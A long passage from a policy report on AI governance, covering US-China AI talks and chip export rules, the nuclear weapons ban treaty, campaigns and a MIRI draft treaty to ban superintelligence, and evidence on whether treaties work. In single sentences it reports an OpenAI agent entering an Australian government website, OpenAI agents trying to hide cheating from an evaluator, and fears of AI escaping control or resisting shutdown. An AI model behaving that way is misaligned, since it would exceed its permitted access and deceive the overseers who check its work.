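The recipient also has to believe the alert. A Tsinghua scholar, whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But an attacker could also claim that a deliberate intrusion was a malfunction. An early alert would be more convincing, especially if it came with logs the other side could check or with help in shutting the agent down. The scholar considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests narrower work, including discussing terminology and having officials rehearse AI emergencies.

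### Chips as an obstacle

The United States restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them by renting time in other countries' data centres. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

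Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chips' capacity. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to an estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also affects much smaller customers. Companies that rent out chips to run shopping or social media recommendations are exempt.

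The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury was therefore tightening access to chips while Bessent, its secretary, led the AI talks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule.

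The rule makes cooperation harder because Beijing can reasonably suspect that American safety proposals are another attempt to hold China back. Because the same negotiators handle both subjects, either government may also be tempted to trade a safety measure for a concession on chips. Bessent denies that the two conflict. He argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that this does not affect the understanding on military decisions.

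His argument has some merit, because a country with a large lead can be more careful and still stay ahead. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system in 300 days and its closest rival in 360. The leader could pause for 42 days and still finish first, which it could not do with a lead of only 10 days. But the rival would have little reason to join a pause that kept it 60 days behind. Export controls may therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder to persuade China to do the same.

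The lead may also shrink. Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips, the most advanced type it may buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own. He thought it was many years behind. Trump was cautious about a complete ban for the same reason, saying that if the United States did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

The rule requires exporters to obtain and keep records showing whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own a data centre's customers. Similar records could help to verify an arms control agreement that limited the training of large models, but China would be unlikely to accept them as evidence if an American export control agency collected them.

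### What the two leaders want from regulation

Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but conceded that AI had "some bad elements". Two days later he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin.

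Xi has been more consistent. At the White House he said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, and his foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing it. According to the Tribune's article, Beijing is probably content with the better rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability". That seems fair, because a government can endorse human control and still build more powerful systems as fast as it can. Neither leader announced a limit on AI capability at any of the three summits.

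Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing globally, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. That would explain why they have so far agreed to exchange information but have not agreed to restrain themselves.

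### Whether two countries are enough

Bilateral talks have the advantage that only two governments have to agree. If each state has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, an agreement that needs two states fails 19 percent of the time, while one that needs ten fails 65 percent of the time. The United States and China also hold most of the world's computing power for AI. Other states could later join an agreement that the two had drafted, as happened with the American and Soviet draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

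The talks have also moved fairly quickly. The first session, in New York, came four months after the agreement in Beijing, and Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But the talks have produced few commitments that either side could be accused of breaking.

The two sides also have no way to check each other. A foreign observer cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for an officer's approval, because a software change alone may alter that. The American and Soviet navies could manage without inspectors because each could see what the other's ships were doing. The military understanding that Bessent described would need either inspections, which neither government has offered, or a good deal of trust.

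Other countries have no part in the arrangement, though AI incidents can affect them. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Canberra when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June. The Tribune's article also warns that the two powers may settle the meaning of "incident" and "capability threshold" between themselves and present the definitions to everyone else. It urges India to help shape them now. The two governments could reduce this problem by publishing their reporting format and letting other countries use it.

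The arrangement also relies heavily on Trump and Xi. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the relationship between the two men now defined relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Their rapport has brought the subject back after two years of silence. But the trade truce expires in January, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), and a quarrel over tariffs could halt the AI talks, which the same officials conduct. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The channel would be more likely to outlast him if permanent officials on both sides ran it and met on fixed dates, as the American and Soviet navies did after 1972.

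## Treaties led by campaigners: the nuclear weapons ban and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The talks between Washington and Beijing can go only as far as the two governments want. Campaigners against nuclear weapons tried to get around a similar limit by persuading countries without the weapons to ban them. This led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. Other campaigners now want a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks. The US government now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which may confuse debate about a ban.

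### How the nuclear ban avoided a veto

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of several hundred groups, began in Australia in 2007. Its founders learned from the campaign against landmines, which had won a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. They also needed a new place to negotiate because the usual forum for disarmament treaties, the 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, decides by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the 1990s.

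In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria helped to shift the debate from numbers of warheads to what nuclear explosions do to people. They held conferences where relief organisations explained that they could not cope with even one explosion over a city. Countries without nuclear weapons had only watched the talks about warhead numbers, but at these conferences they could speak as potential victims.

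They then took the question to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In late 2016, despite American objections, the Assembly voted to open negotiations under its own rules, which allow a two-thirds majority to adopt a text. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, which reportedly hosts American bombs, voted against it, having attended because its parliament insisted. Singapore abstained. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

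The nuclear states stayed away from the negotiations and so gave up any chance to weaken the treaty's wording. But they did not need to weaken it, because a treaty binds only the countries that join.

### What the treaty forbids and who has joined

Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it applies the same rules to every member. A nuclear-armed state could destroy its arsenal before joining, or join first and destroy it under inspection within a fixed time, which members have set at no more than ten years. Members must also help victims of nuclear weapons and clean up contaminated land, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review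 Conference*.

The treaty took effect in January 2021. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that 75 states have joined and another 26 have signed without ratifying. Together they make up just over half of the world's countries. Growth has slowed. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reported 73 members in March 2025. South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both gave up nuclear weapons, are members. No member of NATO has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which also rely on American nuclear protection.

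Nearly all members of the nuclear weapons ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining required little of them. The countries that would have to give something up have not joined.

### The first review conference

Members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, but 46 other countries that have not signed came as observers. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that members agreed on a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. It will match affected communities with governments and charities that offer help. Members postponed a trust fund, so the programme will depend on voluntary offers.

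The final declaration called it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. It warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the danger, and urged nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control.

In May, by contrast, the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without an agreed text. Vietnam's ambassador, Do Hung Viet, who chaired that review, urged the ban treaty's members in December to recruit more countries. Those members reached agreement more easily largely because the governments that had blocked it in May were absent or attended as observers without a vote.

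### Whether the ban changes anything

Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had affected the nuclear powers. Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before the conference, and France widened its compensation law for test victims during it. The timing makes some influence plausible, but veterans in both countries had campaigned for decades, and neither measure reduced a nuclear arsenal.

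More broadly, ICAN claims that the treaty will make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for poison gas and landmines. At their 2025 meeting, the treaty's members declared that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone. PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari*, published by an Italian partner of ICAN, quotes Parke as saying that the growing majority puts more pressure on nuclear states and their allies.

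The treaty banning landmines is an encouraging example up to a point. The United States never joined it but mostly stopped using landmines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty. The norm was strong while its members felt safe, but nuclear weapons matter most to governments that feel threatened.

The evidence on investment is also mixed. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, partly because international attitudes had changed. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted roughly 340 banks, insurers and funds financing such companies in 2021, and fewer than 290 by early 2024. But total financing did not fall, because the remaining investors could easily replace the ones that left.

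The evidence on the weapons themselves favours sceptics of the nuclear ban. On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France said they intended never to join. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, and notes that some countries are enlarging their stockpiles.

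The treaty has therefore not disarmed anyone, and its main practical benefit so far has been some help for victims. It could matter more if a nuclear state wanted to disarm and needed an agreed procedure, or if voters in an allied country demanded the removal of American bombs. Nine years is too short to rule this out. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not agree to destroy their stocks until 1993.

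### The campaign against superintelligence

Campaigners against superintelligence have one advantage over ICAN, because nobody would have to give up a weapon already in service. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban that would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

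The signatories came from different professions and political camps. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. The statement's website now shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

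The text is easy to sign partly because it does not define the line between advanced AI and superintelligence or specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

In March 2026 many of the same people backed a more specific proposal, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) summarises. The declaration repeated the call for a halt and added demands for off-switches, a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and criminal penalties for some executives.

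The campaign reached legislatures in September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American bill that would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Neither bill has become law.

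Campaigners disagree about whether slowing AI development would be enough. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers for a ban on superintelligence. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, he replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, welcomed governments' calls for a slower pace but also wanted licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He wanted countries to close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

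Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could follow ICAN's route, since a majority of the UN General Assembly could start negotiations without the United States or China. The treaty would at first bind almost no frontier AI developers. But it might have more force than the nuclear ban if the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea joined. AI developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips, whereas no nuclear power depends on members of the nuclear ban for its warheads.

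### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls find widespread worry about AI, but support for stopping it depends on the question asked. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, while 25 percent were opposed. Among Republicans, 63 percent were in favour.

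In the same month the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online whether to pause AI development to reduce its risks. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent wanted a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent did not know. The difference in questions probably explains more of the gap between the polls than the difference in samples. Data for Progress described a bill that promised rules and a regulator, and its question combined two measures, so readers cannot tell from the result how many people want each one. Only 7 percent of its respondents gave neither answer, against 22 percent in the Public First poll.

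CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in its own September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found that 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

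The Future of Life Institute had commissioned its own survey of 2,000 adults a year earlier. Nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to be developed slowly and under heavy regulation, although most expected somebody to build superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A campaign group's survey deserves extra caution, but later polls by others also found strong support for regulation.

These answers are more about people's goals than about what they would accept to reach them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. That suggests room for an agreement, but people who want human control would not necessarily accept Chinese inspectors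 in American data centres.

### A complete draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has written the most detailed proposal for a treaty banning superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

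An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the Council would manage the details. In an emergency, it could tighten limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The main limits concern the computation used to train a model, measured in operations:

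- Countries would ban any training run above 10^24 operations.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check that it used only approved methods.
- Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 without permission.
- For models that already existed, further training above 10^23 operations would be illegal.

The top limit is a hundred times lower than the 10^26 that regulators have often used as a threshold, and lower than the roughly 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to leave a margin for better training methods, and describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

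Countries would also have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and house it in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. They would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

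### How long a small cluster would need

The register and the training limits work together. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that, or roughly 10^15. At that rate, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, and a registered cluster of 100 chips would need 117 days.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | How easily authorities could find them |
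|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Increasingly difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Easy |

The arithmetic is correct, and it means the largest unregistered cluster could pass the approval threshold in a week but would take much longer to break the ban. The registration limit is also much lower than the limit in the American chip rule of November 2026, which lets a Chinese company rent about 750 such chips without a licence. That many chips could reach 10^24 operations in about 16 days.

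The timetable is less consistent. The fifth article gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. The longer period looks more realistic because the smallest clusters are the hardest to find, but a hidden cluster of 90 chips could finish five illegal training runs in that time.

### Inspections and violations

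Inspectors and cameras would constantly monitor registered sites, and inspectors could repeat some of the declared work to check that owners had described it honestly. Any member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but made them easier to block. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. In the draft, an inspection needs the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run independent intelligence operations, forbidding them to hide from each other's satellites, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. These terms may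 be the strictest that either government would accept, but they place the weakest checks on the two most important countries.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The member taking action would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat ended, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

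These actions could also target countries that never joined or had left. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to remove or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can leave on three months' notice and keep its nuclear plants, as North Korea did.

### Whether inspectors could verify a halt

Advocates of a halt argue that training a frontier model takes equipment too scarce and conspicuous to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. One H100 processor draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips countries declare, and visit any site with unexplained power use. Scher and colleagues suggest checking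 aluminium smelters in case somebody has converted one into a data centre.

Inspectors would also have to determine what the chips are being used for. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow cables between chips could permit ordinary use while preventing large training runs. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace on-site inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable controls to take another two to five years.

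AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for such technology. The United States and China could place inspectors in each other's leading laboratories to question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Since companies already keep most of these records, inspectors would mainly need permission to see them. The article compares this to how American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases.

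Sceptics reply that no government would hand its best companies' secrets to a rival. The article answers that rivals can already steal most of these secrets through spies and hackers, so inspections would reveal little more. The article is right that security is weak, but a government can tolerate some theft and still refuse inspections. Researchers at Chatham House have judged that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. The article also suggests using companies' own AI agents to search the records for violations, which looks risky given that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator.

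### Hidden chips and better methods

Records of recent chip sales would miss some of the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government that secretly assembled 1,000 of them could reach the 10^24 limit in 12 days, and intelligence services might not detect a cluster that small.

How much this matters depends on what 10^24 operations can produce. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26, so a secret laboratory of that size could not keep up with today's leading developers using the same methods. But training methods are improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the secret laboratory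 could train it in 12 days. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three.

In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, Miotti concedes that the hardware needed for superintelligence could shrink enough within a few years to make monitoring impossible, and he treats this as a reason to act quickly.

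The MIRI draft would try to stop the improvement itself by restricting research on more efficient training methods and chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. A research ban would also be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new method, and American courts have never settled whether the government may classify ideas that private citizens produce.

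Part of the draft's reasoning is also out of date. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could automate much of that research, governments would also have to control how models were used, which would mean more intrusive inspections. By November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was reporting evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Inspections inside laboratories would address this better than a register of chips, since inspectors could examine the largest computing jobs and limit how long agents work unsupervised.

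### Whether governments would accept the costs

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, doubts that verification is the main problem. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that governments will not restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage, particularly when a rival may be cheating. He points out that Chinese companies made more advanced chips within a year of American controls meant to stop them. He would prefer that governments require human approval for lethal force and set up crisis hotlines, because he thinks each country gains from these whatever its rivals do.

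His alternative is less self-enforcing than he suggests, because an army whose drones wait for approval may lose to one whose drones do not. Advocates of a halt argue that superintelligence differs from a drone because it could escape the control of the country that built it. If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to hold back even without trusting the other. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence is. Neither Trump nor Xi has acted as though he believed that AI built by his own country could destroy that country.

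Whether a halt would be worth the lost benefits depends on the same question. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But general-purpose models would stop improving, and the technology's owners would lose a great deal of money. Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which many experts consider plausible. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 800,000, and faster medical progress might save more people than that. Nobody can measure the probability, and these figures leave out future generations.

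A halt could also give governments new ways to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it. If it is distant, the draft would create the surveillance powers without removing an immediate threat.

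### Enforcement by force

Scher and colleagues openly include military action because they think a clear threat would deter cheating and make strikes less likely. They cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The aftermath weakens their case because the strikes ended routine checks on Iran's most dangerous uranium. Strikes on data centres could similarly drive the remaining chips into hiding.

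The threat would also be unequal. A strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country and could start a war far worse than the violation it was meant to stop. The two Council members could therefore threaten other countries much more safely than they could threaten each other. Smaller states might see this as a harsher version of the division between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

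Another danger is a mistaken strike. The draft allows a member to act on "credible evidence", and if 50 governments judged that evidence separately, the chance that at least one would get it wrong would be much higher than for any single government, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each had a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 percent. Requiring the Council's approval first would reduce that risk, but it would also let the United States or China block a strike on an ally that was cheating.

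Miotti relies on export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence instead. These are slower, and a determined government may endure them, as North Korea has, but they leave time to correct an error. His approach suits a treaty for the period when superintelligence still requires huge data centres, because officials would have months to notice one under construction. It would offer little protection once a small hidden cluster was enough to build it.

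Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign. They sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations, then adds secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on dangerous systems and advance notice of large training runs. Only afterwards would the two governments test inspections and negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 is an early step on that route. Advance notice of training runs would be a more demanding next step, because each government would have to learn its companies' plans and share them with its main rival.

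## What the cases show about institutional design and political leadership

Since 1946 governments have tried to manage catastrophic technological risks with vetoes, majority votes, inspectors, voluntary reports, trade bans and moral appeals. The table compares eleven arrangements and leaves out proposals that no government has adopted, such as the draft treaty to halt superintelligence.

| Case | Who decides | Can a member veto? | How anyone checks | Cost of staying outside | Where companies stood | Who led | Result |
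|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | Not over punishment | International ownership of dangerous plants | None, since it never began | Minor role | Baruch, for Truman | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | IAEA board by majority, reviews by consensus | At reviews and in the Security Council | Accounts, cameras, inspectors | Harder access to nuclear technology | Plant operators accept inspection | Aiken, then the superpowers | Nine nuclear powers, and no limits on their arsenals |
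| Montreal Protocol | Members, by double majority | No | Government reports, air measurements | Lost trade in the chemicals | DuPont opposed limits, then backed them | Tolba, Benedick, Reagan | 99.5 percent of the chemicals gone |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members, by consensus | Yes | Yearly reports that about half submit | Almost none | American drug companies opposed visits | Nixon at the start | A ban that the Soviet Union broke on a vast scale |
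| Chemical Weapons Convention | Executive council, by vote | No | Inspectors | Lost trade in some chemicals | American chemical companies helped design it | George H. W. Bush | All declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Financial Action Task Force | 40 members, by consensus | Yes | Reviews by other members | Banks withdraw | Banks fear fines and avoid listed countries | G7 leaders | Better laws, weak enforcement |
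| Financial Stability Board | Members, by consensus | Yes | Reviews by other members | Criticism | No seat | Brown and other G20 leaders | Common rules where regulators want them |
| AI summits and Seoul pledges | Each government and company for itself | Not needed | Companies judge themselves | None | Twenty made pledges | Sunak, then other hosts | A scientific report and a testing network |
| UN bodies and the 2026 call | General Assembly, by majority | Only in the Security Council | Nobody yet | None | OpenAI and Anthropic asked for shared standards | Stubb and Støre | A panel, a dialogue and a request |
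| US–China AI talks | Two presidents | Yes, both | Nobody | Others cannot join | No formal part | Trump and Xi | A channel without published rules |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Members, by vote if needed | No | Inspection of any disarmament | Some stigma | Some investors sold shares | Austria, Mexico, Norway and ICAN | 75 members, none with nuclear weapons |

### Penalties, vetoes and inspections

The Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and, less completely, the Non-Proliferation Treaty have changed what many countries do. Under each, a country that refuses the rules loses something it wants, such as trade in chemicals, payments through foreign banks or easy access to nuclear technology. Countries lose very little by staying out of the AI arrangements, the Biological Weapons Convention or the nuclear weapons ban, and these have done little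 to restrain governments that disagreed with them.

The veto explains less about these cases than the attention it has received since 1946 would suggest. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) decides by consensus, yet it got many countries to change their laws, because most of the countries it listed were not members and could not block its decisions. Consensus became an obstacle when Ukraine wanted the FATF to blacklist Russia, which is a member. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has no veto, but the countries that might have used one stayed out of it. Majority voting can produce a treaty with strict wording, but it does not oblige any country to join.

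Having inspectors does not reliably predict whether an agreement succeeds. The Montreal Protocol has none, yet scientists detected illegal production of CFC-11 by measuring the air. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, but they could not find what Syria had hidden. An agreement seems to need inspectors mainly when cheating leaves no trace that outsiders can detect.

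The chemical industry backed the ozone and chemical weapons treaties partly because it expected to lose business without them. Several AI companies now ask for international rules too, but none of them would lose a market if governments failed to agree.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked without penalties or inspectors, and the voluntary halt on mirror bacteria may also work without them, because the parties to each have little to gain by cheating. Penalties seem to matter most where a country gains by breaking the rules while others keep them.

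Some of the cooperation credited to penalties may also be due to easier problems. Governments more readily accept penalties on things they can do without. CFCs had substitutes, and most armies had little use for poison gas by the 1990s. The eleven cases differ in too many ways to show whether the penalties produced the cooperation or whether easy cooperation made the penalties acceptable.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

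Statistical research covers many more treaties, though in less detail. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to find every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies. The researchers analysed 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

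In a study of treaties in six policy areas, those on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, although individual results varied widely.

Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, although it was a trade treaty. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, raises trade between its members by about 23 percent on average,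 and trade between members and outsiders by about 14 percent.

In the five weaker areas, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. The researchers use "enforcement" to mean the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority will impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

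This fits the four successes in the table, and it is a warning for AI diplomacy, which so far consists mostly of transparency measures. An incident register can still serve its purpose of helping governments learn about a danger. But the results give little reason to expect that publishing a company's breaches would be enough to stop them.

Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also did better, especially those among fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman think large conferences weaken a text step by step to satisfy everyone. Large conferences can also fail to produce any text, as when talks on a UN treaty against plastic pollution collapsed for the second time in August 2025. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* quotes two scholars who see "institutional paralysis" across environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by starting with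 24 signatories and a penalty that drew in the rest.

The study's most surprising result was that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none by the time they took legal force, as Steven Hoffman explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders. The researchers infer that negotiating a treaty may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, a quick declaration such as Burnham's Manchester compact could achieve more than its lack of legal force suggests. But the study looked at treaties, whose signatories expected to be bound, and some governments may have signed when they were already changing course.

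The World Health Organization's 2010 voluntary code on recruiting health workers from poorer countries is a less encouraging example. Four years later, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* knew of no significant change in policy or regulation that the code had directly caused.

There are several reasons not to read the meta-analysis as proof that security treaties fail:

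- The researchers converted results to z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A treaty that cuts pollution by 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4. One that cuts it by 40 percent with a standard error of 20 scores only 2. The score therefore partly reflects how precisely somebody measured the effect.
- Countries choose which treaties to join, and often choose those they already expect to keep. Comparing members with non-members can then make a treaty look better than it is. If repressive governments join for the prestige, the bias runs the other way.
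- Researchers can count tariffs and trade every year, but nobody can count the nuclear wars or pandemics that a treaty prevented.
- Two-country agreements, such as New START and the agreement on incidents at sea, fell outside the study.

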